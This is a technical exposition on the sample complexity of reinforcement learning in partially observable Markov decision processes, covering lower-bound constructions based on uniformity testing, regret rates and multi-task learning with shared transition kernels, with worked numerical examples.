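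As with continuous observations, the size of the state space now matters only through log N. If there are infinitely many possible states, the learner needs a class of models with a finite description, such as transition probabilities that are linear in known features. The guarantee again requires that this class contains the true model.

### Decodable systems

A low transition rank also helps with decodable systems. Their bound of SA^m H² log N/ε² becomes

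d · A^m · H² · log N/ε²,

where d is the transition rank. The bound of Efroni and colleagues has the same form, except that its N counts value functions instead of models. The swap that is impossible for revealing POMDPs in general is therefore possible under decodability.

Which count is smaller depends on the problem. For a robot with a camera, a model has to assign a probability to every image in every state, while a value function may only need a few features of the image. With finite tables, the model often has fewer unknowns, because the value function has a separate entry for every recent history and next action, or (OA)^m entries per step. In the running example that is 40,000 for m = 2 and 1.6 billion for m = 4, while the model has 900 unknowns per step for every m.

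### Competing only with short-memory policies

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues, 2022) avoids models by setting an easier goal. The learner tries to match the best policy in a given class, where each policy looks only at the last M observations and actions. It uses a second class of functions to estimate future reward from this memory and the current observation.

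Such a function has to be right on average for each hidden state, although the learner never sees the state. With the 0.6 and 0.4 emission matrix, suppose the future reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. A function that gives 3 after observation 1 and −2 after observation 2 has the correct averages, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. Its two values differ by 5, while the rewards it estimates differ by only 1, a ratio of 1/α. A poor sensor therefore makes these estimates noisy, and the factor 1/α² returns.

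The *PO-bilinear rank* replaces the number of states. It is defined using the average error of a candidate pair of policy and function, measured on data that another policy collected. The rank is the smallest dimension in which this error can always be written as the inner product of two vectors, one for the policy that collected the data and one for the candidate pair. If the rank is small, the pigeonhole argument works as before. The number of episodes then depends on the rank and on the logarithms of the sizes of the policy and function classes, so a large observation space matters only if it makes the rank or the classes large.

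The learner is no longer compared with the best policy overall. In the crying baby example, even the best policy based on the latest sound alone may do noticeably worse than V*. A longer memory narrows the gap, but the number of episodes contains a factor of A^M, which for the running example's four actions is 16 with a memory of two steps and 1,024 with a memory of five.

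## Which of these factors can no algorithm avoid?

Some factors in the upper bound could come from the algorithm or from a loose proof. Lower bounds show which of them are real.

The strongest lower bounds for revealing POMDPs come from *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*. Chen and colleagues prove there that, in the single-step case, every algorithm needs on the order of

S · √O · A · H/(α²ε²)

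episodes. For m ≥ 2, the number is on the order of

max(S^1.5, SA) · √O · A^(m−1) · H/(α²ε²),

with a constant that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In both cases the algorithm has to output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 3/4 on every POMDP in a certain family. The theorems hold under these conditions:

| | m = 1 | m ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| States and observations | O ≥ S ≥ 5 | O ≥ S ≥ 10 |
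| Actions | A ≥ 3 | A ≥ 3 |
| Horizon | H ≥ 4 log₂ S | H ≥ 8 log₂ S + 2m |
| Revealing constant | α ≤ 1/(5H) | α ≤ 0.1 |
| Accuracy | ε ≤ 0.01 | ε ≤ 0.01 |

If there are fewer observations than states, both bounds still hold with O in place of S. They stop growing once they reach the order of S · A^(H/2) · H/ε², because a learner whose observations are nearly useless can resort to guessing.

The earlier calculations used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, but with H = 20 the single-step theorem requires both to be at most 0.01. If both are 0.01, and we drop constants and logarithms, the lower bound for the running example is about 6 × 10^11 episodes and the upper bound is about 3 × 10^16. The lower bound is below its ceiling of 2 × 10^12, but the ceiling would apply if α were below about 0.005. The theorem for m = 2 requires a horizon of at least 31 steps when there are ten states, so it does not cover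 the running example.

### The bounds they replaced

Before this work there were two kinds of lower bound. For one of them, Liu and colleagues proved that learning a policy of constant accuracy takes at least on the order of min(1/(αH), A^(H−1)) + A^(m−1) episodes. The term A^(m−1) comes from a combination lock with m − 1 secret actions, which satisfies the m-step revealing condition. With the running example's numbers and α = 0.01, the whole expression is about 6 episodes.

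The other kind of bound came from two special cases of revealing POMDPs, the fully observable MDP and the *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees one of O contexts and picks one of A actions. Together they imply a bound of order (H · min(S, O) · A + OA)/ε², which is 10 million episodes in the running example with ε = 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on α, since neither special case has a hidden state.

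For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these older results still give the largest lower bound described here, 100,000 episodes. The upper bound is 7 × 10^11 episodes.

In the earlier bounds, α and ε never appear in the same term, so those bounds left open whether a poor sensor multiplies the number of episodes needed for accuracy or only adds to it. It only adds for single-step revealing POMDPs with deterministic transitions, where the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs a number of episodes that grows like the larger of 1/α² and 1/ε². When α and ε are both 0.01, 1/α² and 1/ε² are each 10,000, while 1/(α²ε²) is 100 million. The new lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve the smaller rate in general. It also settles the power of 1/α, which was previously known only to be between 1 and 2.

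### A tree, a lock and a faint signal

The proofs use a POMDP where the learner must find the one good entrance among many, using only a very faint signal. The simplest version, with m = 2, has three parts.

The episode begins at the root of a tree whose states the agent can see. As in the hard instance for fully observable MDPs, the agent chooses when to leave the tree, from which leaf and by which action. Each combination of these choices is an entrance to the second part, so there are on the order of SAH entrances. At most one entrance is good, meaning that it leads to a good hidden state with a small probability p and otherwise to a bad one. All other entrances always lead to the bad state.

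The second part is a blank combination lock, whose secret sequence of actions is the password. At the last step, the reward is 1 with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad state.

An agent that waits at the root for the whole episode gets a reward of (1 + p)/4. With p = 0.08, the three options have these values:

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Use a wrong entrance | 0.25 |
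| Wait at the root | 0.27 |
| Use the good entrance and then the password | 0.29 |

This means that an algorithm that reliably finds 0.01-optimal policies also reliably detects whether a good entrance exists. If no entrance is good, the best policy is to wait, and any policy within 0.01 of it must wait more than half of the time. If one entrance is good, any policy within 0.01 of the best must wait less than half of the time.

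The third part makes the POMDP revealing. One known action, which is never part of the password, takes the agent out of the lock and shows it a single reading. The episode then gives no reward. If the agent was in the bad state, all readings are equally likely. If it was in the good state, the readings form pairs, and in each pair one has probability (1 + σ)/O and the other (1 − σ)/O. The learner does not know which member of any pair is the more likely one. The revealing constant α of this POMDP is at least about σ/2. (Some observations serve as labels for the tree's states, so the number of readings is somewhat below O, which changes only the constants.)

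The learner can test an entrance in two ways. It can enter and guess the whole password, which takes an exponential number of attempts, or it can repeatedly enter, take the revealing action and look at the reading. Even the good entrance leads to the good state only with probability p, so the readings after it deviate from uniform by a relative amount of pσ instead of σ.

### Why testing for uniformity costs √O

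*Uniformity testing* is the classical statistical problem of deciding whether samples come from the uniform distribution or from one whose relative deviation from it is at least σ. Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that this takes on the order of √O/σ² samples.

Suppose there are 50 possible readings and σ = 0.2. A learner that knew which reading in each pair was more likely could count how often those 25 readings occur. Their expected fraction is 0.5 under the uniform distribution and 0.6 under the other, so after about 25 samples the two differ by one standard deviation. In general this takes about 1/σ² samples, however many readings there are.

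Without knowing which reading in each pair is more likely, the learner gets no information from a single sample, because every reading has probability exactly 1/50 when averaged over all the ways to choose the more likely ones. The learner can only use matches between samples. Two samples match with probability 1/50 = 0.02 under the uniform distribution and (1 + σ²)/50 = 0.0208 under the uneven one, where the more likely readings repeat more often.

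With 250 samples there are 31,125 pairs. The expected number of matches is 622 for the uniform distribution and 647 for the uneven one, with a standard deviation of about 25. So it takes 250 samples, ten times as many as before, for these expected numbers to differ by one standard deviation.

The same calculation works for any O and σ. With n samples there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches differs by about σ²n²/(2O) and the standard deviation is about n/√(2O). The difference reaches one standard deviation when n is about √(2O)/σ². Testing therefore takes fewer samples than estimating the whole distribution, which would take on the order of O/σ².

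To show that no other statistic does better, even for a learner that adapts its choices to what it has seen, Chen and colleagues use a technique named after the statistician Yuri Ingster. It compares the data that a learner collects if no entrance is good with the average of the data over all the possible patterns of more likely readings. We can write a pattern as a list μ of plus and minus ones, with one entry for each of the K pairs of readings. Draw two patterns μ and μ′ at random, and let D be the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. The chi-squared divergence, which measures how different the two kinds of data are, is then at most about

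E[exp(n · (pσ)² · |D|/K)] − 1,

where n is the number of readings from the good entrance. Two random patterns agree on about half of the pairs, so |D| is typically about √K. The exponent is therefore about n(pσ)²/√K, and the two kinds of data remain hard to distinguish until n is on the order of √K/(pσ)². The full expression has a second term for episodes in which the learner played the complete password, and this term stays small until there are about 1/p² such episodes.

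Since p is proportional to ε and σ to α, testing one entrance takes on the order of √O/(α²ε²) readings. With O = 50 and α = ε = 0.01, that is about 7 × 10^8. An episode tests only one entrance, and the learner must test all of them before it can conclude that none is good. There are on the order of SAH entrances, and multiplying by this number gives the lower bound for two-step revealing POMDPs, except that the bound has one more factor of A.

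### The single-step version

For m = 1, every observation has to reveal something about the state, so observations inside the lock cannot be blank. This version has no revealing action. The agent receives a reading at every step inside the lock, drawn from the uniform distribution in the bad state and from the uneven one in the good state.

Each reading after the first in an episode is informative only if the agent has taken the right password actions so far. If the password is random, each guess is right with probability 1/A. The average number of informative readings per episode is therefore less than 1 + 1/A + 1/A² + …, which is at most 1.5 for A ≥ 3.

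These repeated readings also explain the condition α ≤ 1/(5H). An agent that happens to follow the password sees up to H readings from the uneven distribution, and each can multiply the odds of being in the good state by up to 1 + σ. The proof needs the product (1 + σ)^H to stay below a constant, so σ can be at most about 1/(2H). In the two-step version, the revealing action gives only one informative reading per episode, so α can be as large as 0.1 for any horizon.

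For the running example, the construction uses a tree of seven states with four leaves, two lock states and 40 readings in 20 pairs. The agent can leave each leaf at any of 16 steps by any of three actions, so there are 192 entrances. The explicit version of the theorem includes a constant of 1/20,000 and, with α = ε = 0.01, gives a lower bound of about 27,000 episodes. The figure of 6 × 10^11 therefore shows how the number of episodes scales, but the bound proved for this example is much smaller. Constants like this, like the logarithmic factors in the upper bounds, tend to come from the proof technique.

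### Longer windows and parallel locks

For larger m, Chen and colleagues make the revealing action harder to use. The agent can take it only once every m − 1 steps, so after entering it has to guess m − 2 password actions before it gets a reading. They also replace the single revealing action with a set of them, whose size is proportional to A and of which only one works. The learner has to try about A^(m−2) × A = A^(m−1) combinations for each entrance. The total is then on the order of

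S · √O · A^m · H/(α²ε²),

which is the SA part of the maximum. Since entrances also open only once every m − 1 steps, there are fewer of them, which is why the constant shrinks with m.

The other part, S^1.5, comes from a different instance with on the order of S parallel locks, all with the same password. Each entrance leads to a random lock. The agent can see which lock it is in, but each lock has its own unknown pattern of more likely readings.

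The learner can't pool readings from different locks, because a match between two samples is informative only if both came from the same lock. If there are L locks, two samples come from the same lock and show the same reading with probability about 1/(LO). The learner is therefore testing for uniformity over L × O outcomes instead of O, which takes on the order of √(SO)/(α²ε²) readings. The extra factor of √S means ten times as many readings for each entrance in a machine with 100 states.

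This construction needs at least two steps. One observation shows which lock the agent is in and the next is the reading, so on the order of S + O different observations are enough to produce S × O outcomes. The construction has only one revealing action instead of a set, so its bound lacks the first instance's factor of A. The theorem's bound therefore uses the larger of S^1.5 and SA, and the parallel locks give the larger term when S > A².

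An algorithm can learn a fully observable MDP with a number of episodes proportional to S, so the S^1.5 factor means that hidden states make the dependence on S strictly worse, even when the observations reveal them.

### Why regret grows as T^(2/3)

The same instance also matters for regret, because for m ≥ 2 the revealing actions can be ones that no good policy would take. In the lock, taking the revealing action ends the agent's chance of a reward and adds at least 0.25 to its regret. An agent that plays for reward instead learns almost nothing about the state.

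Write R for S√O · A^m · H/α², so that finding the good entrance takes about R/ε² episodes with revealing actions. A learner that does this loses a constant amount in each of them, for a total of about R/ε². A learner that does not find the entrance loses about ε in each of the T episodes, for a total of εT. Its regret is therefore at least on the order of the smaller of R/ε² and εT. The lower bound can use whichever ε is worst for the learner, and this is the one that makes the two totals equal, ε = (R/T)^(1/3). The regret is then of order

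R^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Chen and colleagues prove this bound for O ≥ S ≥ 8, with the same conditions on A, H and α as before and a constant again proportional to 1/m. An algorithm that explores for a while and then commits to a policy has the same dependence on T, so more careful exploration cannot improve the exponent of T.

The T^(2/3) term stops applying in extremely long runs, because a learner can avoid the revealing action and search for the entrance and the password by trial and error. Each attempt loses only about ε in reward, since a wrong entrance yields almost as much as waiting. This leads to a term of order √(S · A^(H/2) · H · T), which grows more slowly with T than the T^(2/3) term but starts out much larger. For ten states, four actions, 50 observations, 32 steps, m = 2 and α = 0.1, the T^(2/3) term applies from about four million episodes until about 2 × 10^23, when the other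 term becomes smaller.

The single-step case has no such conflict between information and reward. Regret of order √T is possible, and the lower bound has the same growth:

√(S · √O · A · H · T/α²).

This follows from the bound on the number of episodes by the usual conversion from regret to sample complexity. The best upper bound, also by Chen and colleagues, is about 1,600 times larger in the running example. Both grow like 1/α, while the previous best upper bound grew like 1/α².

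The argument for T^(2/3) suggests that √T might be achievable for m ≥ 2 if every sequence of m − 1 actions must reveal something. Chen and colleagues left open whether this requirement is enough. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* proves a result of this kind for games against an opponent that reacts to the learner. It assumes that, whatever policy the learner follows, the next few observations distinguish any two candidate models. The lock violates this assumption because two locks with different good entrances produce identical blanks under any policy that never takes the revealing action.

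Under that assumption, an algorithm based on optimistic maximum likelihood has regret of order √T when the other parameters are fixed. The assumption compares models instead of mixtures of hidden states, so it is not exactly the condition Chen and colleagues proposed. The result still supports their explanation that the conflict between information and reward causes the faster growth.

### Upper and lower bounds side by side

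The table compares the number of episodes that suffice with the number that every algorithm needs when O is at least SA. For m ≥ 2 there are two lower bounds, and the larger one applies.

| Factor | Upper bound, any m | Lower bound, m = 1 | m ≥ 2, one lock | m ≥ 2, parallel locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | S² | S | S | S^1.5 |
| Observations | O | √O | √O | √O |
| Actions | A^m | A | A^m | A^(m−1) |
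| Revealing constant | 1/α² | 1/α² | 1/α² | 1/α² |
| Accuracy | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Horizon | H³ | H | H | H |

The upper and lower bounds have the same powers of α and ε, and the same power of A except in the version with parallel locks. For the running example, with α = ε = 0.01, the upper bound is about 51,000 times the lower bound. That ratio is the product of H² = 400, S = 10, √O ≈ 7 and the upper bound's factor 1 + SA/O = 1.8.

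The largest part of the gap between the upper and lower bounds is a factor of H², which has also received the least attention. Chen and colleagues leave powers of H out of their summary of the results and focus on S and O. The lower bound has a single factor of H because the good entrance opens at one particular step, and H enters the fully observable benchmark the same way. Nothing in the hard instances corresponds to the other two factors of H in the upper bound, so they may be avoidable, but no one has proved this.

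The gap in O arises because OMLE has to estimate the whole emission matrix, while the learner in the hard instances only has to test whether a distribution is uniform.

### What stands in the way of closing the gap

A cleverer analysis of the same instances can't raise the lower bound much. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm designed specifically for the parallel locks that needs only about

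S^1.5 · √O · A^m · H/(α²ε²)

episodes, ignoring logarithms. It first goes through every entrance and every possible continuation of the password up to the next revealing step, and tests whether the readings are uniform. Once it has found the good entrance, it learns the rest of the password in blocks. For each block it tries all the combinations of actions, takes the revealing action and runs the same test. It never has to estimate the probabilities of the readings.

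The authors believe that the factor of A between this algorithm and the lower bound comes from the analysis and that a better proof might remove it. Ignoring powers of H, the remaining gap between the lower bound and the general upper bound is √(SO), about 22 in the running example. Closing it would require either a better algorithm for general revealing POMDPs or a hard instance built on a statistical problem harder than uniformity testing. They suggest looking for a harder problem elsewhere in distribution testing.

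Work on related problems has not settled the question either. For its class of games, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* gives upper and lower bounds that match in T and in the eluder dimension but differ by a factor of about H√(Hβ). Here β plays the same role as the likelihood allowance in OMLE. Because β grows with the number of unknowns in the model, this is another form of the same gap.

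### Why a standard tool misses the dependence on O

Many lower bounds for decision-making problems use the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. It measures how much reward a learner must give up to gain information, and the Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm is based on it. One might hope to derive the lower bounds above directly from the DEC, without building special instances.

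This cannot work. For m-step revealing POMDPs, the version of the DEC that applies to finding a good policy is small enough that any lower bound derived from it is at most of order

S · A^m · H²/(α²ε²).

This expression does not contain O. Apart from powers of H, it is smaller than the bound for m ≥ 2 by a factor of at least √O.

The reason is the same as in the example with 50 readings. The DEC compares a reference model with one alternative at a time, and distinguishing the uniform distribution from a single known pattern takes only about 1/σ² samples. Uniformity testing is harder because the learner has to distinguish the uniform distribution from all the patterns at once.

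The upper bounds that use the DEC make up for this with a second factor, the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The hard instances also show why the logarithm of the number of policies cannot replace this factor. In each instance some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, so there are at most A^H policies to consider. The logarithm of this number is H log A, or about 28 in the running example. If the regret depended only on the DEC and H log A, it would not grow with the number of observations O, which would contradict the lower bound. The logarithm of the number of value functions cannot replace the factor either, for the same reason.

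### How the bound fits with results that do not depend on O

The previous section described learners whose sample count does not grow with the number of observations, for example because they know that a gauge has Gaussian noise. This is consistent with the factor √O, because the hard family places no such restriction on the sensor. Either reading in each pair may be the more likely one, so K pairs allow 2^K possible sensors. A learner that knew the noise was Gaussian could rule out almost all of these sensors in advance. If it knew the exact sensor, it could test an entrance with about 1/(α²ε²) readings, without the factor √O.

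For a finite family, the log-bracketing number in the general upper bound is at most the logarithm of the number of models. For the hard family in the running example, that logarithm is about 48, of which 14 comes from the unknown sensor and the rest from the password and the position of the entrance. If the learner knew that its POMDP belonged to this family, the upper bound would be about 8 × 10^13 episodes, which is about 140 times the lower bound rather than 51,000 times. Most of the gap therefore comes from the many other POMDPs of the same size that the learner must also allow for. The upper bound depends on all 18,000 unknowns, whether or not the hard cases involve them.

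## How much is saved when several tasks share the same transitions?

The upper bound for learning a POMDP is proportional to the number of unknown probabilities in the model, which is 18,000 in the running example. A learner that faces several related problems may be able to estimate some of these probabilities from the combined data. Suppose a factory has ten machines that wear and respond to maintenance in the same way, but each has a gauge from a different manufacturer. The ten POMDPs then share a transition kernel, but each has its own emission matrix. An episode on any machine gives information about the kernel, so learning all ten together should take fewer episodes per machine than learning each alone.

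Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave the first theory of such savings for systems with hidden states in *Provable Benefits of Multi-task RL under Non-Markovian Decision Making Processes*. They consider N tasks (in this section N counts tasks, not models) with the same observations, actions and horizon, each with its own dynamics and reward function. The learner knows which task it is playing, an assumption that the next section drops. It has to find one policy per task so that the average loss over all tasks is at most ε.

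### One model class for all tasks

A learner with one task starts from a class of candidate models. With N tasks, it starts from a class of lists, each containing one model per task. If the tasks have nothing in common, the class contains every combination of models. If the tasks share a transition kernel, the class contains only the lists in which all N models have the same kernel.

Huang and colleagues measure the size of this joint class by its bracketing number, the number of brackets needed to cover it. A joint bracket consists of a lower and an upper function for each of the N tasks, and it is as wide as the widest of these N pairs. β_N is the logarithm of the bracketing number, and β_1 is the same quantity for a single task.

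In the earlier coin example, 25 brackets of a certain width covered every possible coin, so ten unrelated coins need 25^10 joint brackets, whose logarithm is about 32. If the learner knows that all ten coins have the same bias, 25 brackets are enough, and the logarithm is about 3.2. If it knows that five coins share one bias and the other five share another, the logarithm is about 6.4. The same theory covers every kind of similarity, because any knowledge that rules out combinations lowers β_N.

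### The algorithm

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, UMT-PSR (upstream multi-task PSR), works for PSRs and therefore also for POMDPs. Like OMLE, it keeps every candidate that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. Each round has four parts:

1. Among the lists still in the set, find the two lists and the N policies, one per task, for which the predictions differ most. The measure is the distance between the two predicted distributions over trajectories, added up over the tasks.
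2. For every task and every step h, play one episode that follows the task's policy up to step h, then takes a random action and a random core action sequence.
3. Add up the log-likelihood of each list over all the tasks.
4. Keep the lists whose total is within about β_N of the highest.

With ten tasks and 20 steps, a round has 200 episodes. After the last round, the algorithm picks any remaining list and computes the best policy for each task in it. Like OMLE, it assumes unlimited computation.

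In the third part, data from one task help the learner with the others. If data from one machine make a kernel implausible, every list with that kernel has a lower likelihood, and the learner drops the kernel for all ten machines.

In the first part, the algorithm measures uncertainty by adding up N separate distances, one for each task, because losses also add up over tasks. A single distance between the joint distributions of all N trajectories would reach its maximum as soon as the two lists disagreed completely about one task, so disagreements about the other tasks could not increase it.

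OMLE explores by looking for high rewards, while UMT-PSR ignores rewards until the end and learns models that are accurate for every policy. The learner can therefore compute a near-optimal policy for any reward that depends on observations and actions, even one chosen after all the data are collected. If the ten tasks differ only in their rewards, the learner could collect all its data on one of them.

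### Why the cost falls with the number of tasks

Huang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that suffices per task is

r · A · U² · H² · β_N / (N · γ² · ε²).

Here r is the rank, U is the number of core action sequences, and 1/γ is the largest factor by which errors in the core tests' probabilities can grow. For N = 1, the bound is the one Chen and colleagues had proved for single tasks under the same condition.

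The proof shows which part of the work the tasks share. As in OMLE, likelihood limits the squared errors of every surviving model on past policies. Here the sum of these errors over all tasks, rounds and steps is at most 2β_N, so the tasks have one error budget between them. The pigeonhole argument, however, has to cover r directions at each of H steps for every task separately, which makes NrH directions. After K rounds, the total loss over the N tasks is then at most of order

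(U/γ) · √(r·H·A·N·β_N/K).

Dividing by N gives the average loss, which is below ε once K exceeds about rHAU²β_N/(Nγ²ε²). Each round has H episodes per task, so the number of episodes per task has a second factor of H.

If the tasks are unrelated, β_N is N times β_1 and learning them together saves no episodes. If all tasks have the same dynamics, β_N equals β_1, so the total number of episodes does not depend on N and the number per task is proportional to 1/N.

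The guarantee bounds only the average loss, so it is weaker than a guarantee for each task. An average loss of 0.1 over ten tasks allows a loss of 1, the largest possible, on one task and no loss on the other nine. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on every task, the learner would have to reduce the average to 0.01. By this bound, that takes a hundred times as many episodes, while sharing among ten tasks reduces the number by at most a factor of ten.

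### Counting shared transitions

With a shared kernel, the joint model has S²A transition probabilities and N·SO emission probabilities per step. Dividing by N gives

H(S²A/N + SO)

unknowns per task, compared with H(S²A + SO) for a task on its own. In the running example with ten machines, the number falls from 18,000 to 10,800. For m = 1 and α = 0.2, the bound falls from about 7 × 10^11 episodes per machine to about 4 × 10^11.

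The ratio of the two counts is the saving,

(1 + SA/O) / (1 + SA/(N·O)).

The denominator is always greater than 1, so the saving stays below 1 + SA/O however many tasks there are. The saving reaches half of that limit when there are SA/O tasks. The factor 1 + SA/O also appears in the best single-task bound of Chen and colleagues, and sharing the kernel among more tasks gradually removes it.

The table compares three systems with four actions and ten tasks each. All counts are unknowns per step and per task.

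| | S = 50, O = 20 | S = 10, O = 50 | S = 10, O = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition unknowns, S²A | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Emission unknowns, SO | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Learning each task alone | 11,000 | 900 | 5,400 |
| Learning ten tasks together | 2,000 | 540 | 5,040 |
| Saving | 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.07 |
| Limit for any number of tasks, 1 + SA/O | 11 | 1.8 | 1.08 |

Sharing a transition kernel helps most when the system has many states and the sensor has few possible readings. With 500 possible readings, nearly all the unknowns are in the emission matrix, which each task still has to learn for itself. Sharing the emission matrix would save more in that case. For example, ten machines with identical gauges but different patterns of wear would have S²A + SO/N = 900 unknowns each, a sixfold saving.

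Sharing saves little when the kernels are similar but not identical. Huang and colleagues also count the unknowns for fully observable tasks whose kernels differ by at most a small total variation distance, a setting that Zhang and Wang studied in 2021. The first kernel adds about S²A · log(HSA/η) per step, where η is the width of the brackets, and each further kernel adds S²A · log(HSAξ/η), where ξ is the largest difference between kernels. In the running example, the theorem requires brackets so narrow that the first logarithm is about 36. With ξ = 0.01, the second is about 31, so each further kernel adds only 13 percent less than the first. The saving is small because the learner has to determine each kernel far more precisely than to within 0.01. If it treated the kernels as identical, an error of 0.01 at each of 19 transitions could add up to 0.19 in the value of a policy, which is more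 than ε = 0.1 allows.

### How much of the saving is real

Sharing transitions changes only the number of unknowns. The rank, the factor for trying action sequences, 1/α² and the explicit H² stay the same. In the running example, multiplying these by 1/ε² gives 4 × 10^7 episodes per unknown. An unlimited number of machines with the same kernel would reduce the bound only by a factor of 1.8. The bound is 9 million times the fully observable benchmark.

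For m ≥ 2, the theorem also starts from a single-task bound that is weaker than the best one. The theorem's bound contains A·U², which equals A^(2m−1) for a revealing POMDP with U = A^(m−1), whereas the best single-task bound contains A^m. With m = 2 and four actions, these factors are 64 and 16. The system with 50 states and 20 observations needs m of at least 2, so its 5.5-fold saving can shrink to about 1.4-fold when compared with the best single-task bound. The size of the reduction depends on how γ relates to α. The extra factor probably comes from the analysis, since the argument for sharing concerns only the likelihood and not how errors grow.

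A more basic limitation is that the saving is a ratio of two upper bounds. Nobody has proved that the number of samples needed to learn a single task must grow with S²A, the number of transition unknowns. The known lower bounds contain S^1.5 or SA, and when the state is fully observable, the number of episodes needed grows only with SA. If the same were true of POMDPs, learning one task alone would take fewer samples than its upper bound suggests, and sharing would save less.

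The saving could also be larger. In the hard instances of Chen and colleagues, the transitions determine a good entrance and a password, and the learner knows neither the transitions nor the emission probabilities. A learner that knew the transitions could work out the entrance and the password and play them immediately, without learning the emission probabilities. The upper bound would still include the samples needed to learn every emission probability.

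Now suppose N tasks share the entrance and the password, but each has its own sensor. As with the parallel locks, where L locks together need √L times as many readings as one, the N tasks need about √N times as many readings in total as one task, or √N times fewer per task. This saves a factor of about 3 for ten tasks and about 30 for a thousand, while the saving in the bound is limited to 1 + SA/O, which is only 1.8 here. This calculation is heuristic and covers one family of POMDPs, but it suggests that learners can save more than the bound shows.

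### Perturbed copies and mixtures

Huang and colleagues give two other examples, in which the tasks have no parameters in common. They model the tasks in both examples as PSRs, whose operators have about r²OAH² unknowns per task, or 8 million in the running example.

In one of them, every task is a perturbed copy of an unknown base model. At each step, a task's operators equal the base operators plus a perturbation from a finite list of D possibilities that the learner knows in advance. The learner has to find the base model once and then identify one perturbation per step for each task, so the count per task is about

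r²OAH²/N + H · log D.

With ten tasks and a list of 1,000 perturbations, the total is 800,000 + 138. The saving is almost exactly tenfold, and it would keep growing in proportion to N for tens of thousands of tasks. This saving depends on the list being finite and short. If the perturbations could be arbitrary, each task would need its own set of operators again.

In the other example, there are k unknown core tasks, and the operators of every task are a weighted average of theirs. The weights are the same at every step and add up to one. For instance, suppose three machines have identical gauges but wear differently. A fourth machine whose kernel is 20 percent of the first machine's, 30 percent of the second's and 50 percent of the third's belongs to this class. The count per task is about

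k · (r²OAH²/N + 1),

so ten tasks built from three core tasks need about 2.4 million unknowns each, and the saving is about N/k. There is none unless the number of tasks exceeds the number of core tasks.

These savings are large because the PSR form has so many unknowns without sharing. If the ten tasks are POMDPs with ten hidden states, a learner that uses this fact has 18,000 unknowns per task without any sharing, compared with 800,000 per task for the perturbed copies with sharing in PSR form. Sharing in PSR form would need around 450 tasks to bring the number per task down to 18,000.

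### A new task with the same transitions

Suppose the factory buys an eleventh machine of the same type, with yet another gauge. The learner has an estimate of the kernel from the first ten. Huang and colleagues have it run a version of OMLE on a restricted class, which contains every POMDP with this kernel and any emission matrix. The count then falls from H(S²A + SO) to

H · S · O,

or from 18,000 to 10,000 in the running example. The saving is exactly 1 + SA/O, the limit that sharing approaches but does not reach. The system with 50 states and 20 observations goes from 11,000 unknowns per step to 1,000, and the one with 500 observations from 5,400 to 5,000.

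The same method works for any known relation between the new task and the old ones. If the new task is a perturbed copy of a base model that the learner has already found, only the H · log D unknowns for the perturbations remain, which is 138 in the example above. If the new task is a mixture of L earlier tasks, about LH unknowns remain, or 200 for ten tasks.

These counts assume that the restricted class contains the true model. An estimated kernel is never exactly right, so Huang and colleagues also prove a bound with an error term. Let κ be the Rényi divergence between the true model and the closest model in the class, under the policy that makes it largest. It measures how much more probable the data are under the true model than under that closest model. It compares only observations and actions, so an error in the kernel matters only to the extent that no emission matrix in the class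 can make up for it.

After K rounds, the loss is at most of order

(U/γ) · √(r·A·H·β₀/K) + √κ,

where β₀ is the log-bracketing number of the restricted class plus a term κKH. This extra term is necessary because even the best model in the class falls behind the truth by up to about κ in log-likelihood per episode. The learner has to widen its allowance as the data accumulate, or it would eventually discard that model.

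Huang and colleagues give κ < ε²/4 as the condition for finding an ε-optimal policy, which is 0.0025 for ε = 0.1. That is small enough for the √κ at the end of the bound. But the bound requires a much more accurate kernel for transfer, because the κKH inside β₀ contributes a loss of (U/γ) · H · √(rAκ), which does not shrink with more data. In the running example with γ = 0.2, this loss is below 0.1 only if κ is below 2.5 × 10^−8. For a fair coin, that means knowing the bias to within about 0.0001.

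### Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate transitions

The theorem for UMT-PSR bounds only errors in the trajectory distributions, but the transfer example uses the transition kernel from UMT-PSR's output. A model can predict trajectories perfectly and still have the wrong kernel, even if the observations are revealing.

Consider a machine with two conditions, equally likely at the start, and episodes of two steps. The gauge has two readings, one for each condition, and sometimes shows the wrong one. Two models of this machine are:

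| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the condition changes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability that the gauge is right | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability that both readings agree | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The two readings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.516 in model A and 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.516 in model B. In both models, each possible reading comes up half of the time. So no number of two-step episodes can distinguish A from B, although the revealing constant is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B.

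More machines would not necessarily help. If every gauge is right at most 75 percent of the time, model B can fit the data from each machine by treating its gauge as twice as informative as it really is. But if A is true and the next machine has a perfect gauge, its two readings will agree 90 percent of the time, while B's kernel allows at most 60 percent agreement when the two possible values are equally common. A learner that has transferred B's kernel cannot fit the new data with any emission matrix.

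Longer episodes make the two models distinguishable, but the difference is small. With a third reading, the first and third readings agree with probability 0.513 in model A and 0.503 in model B. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 10,000 episodes. A learner whose predictions only need to be accurate to within 0.1 does not need to collect that many.

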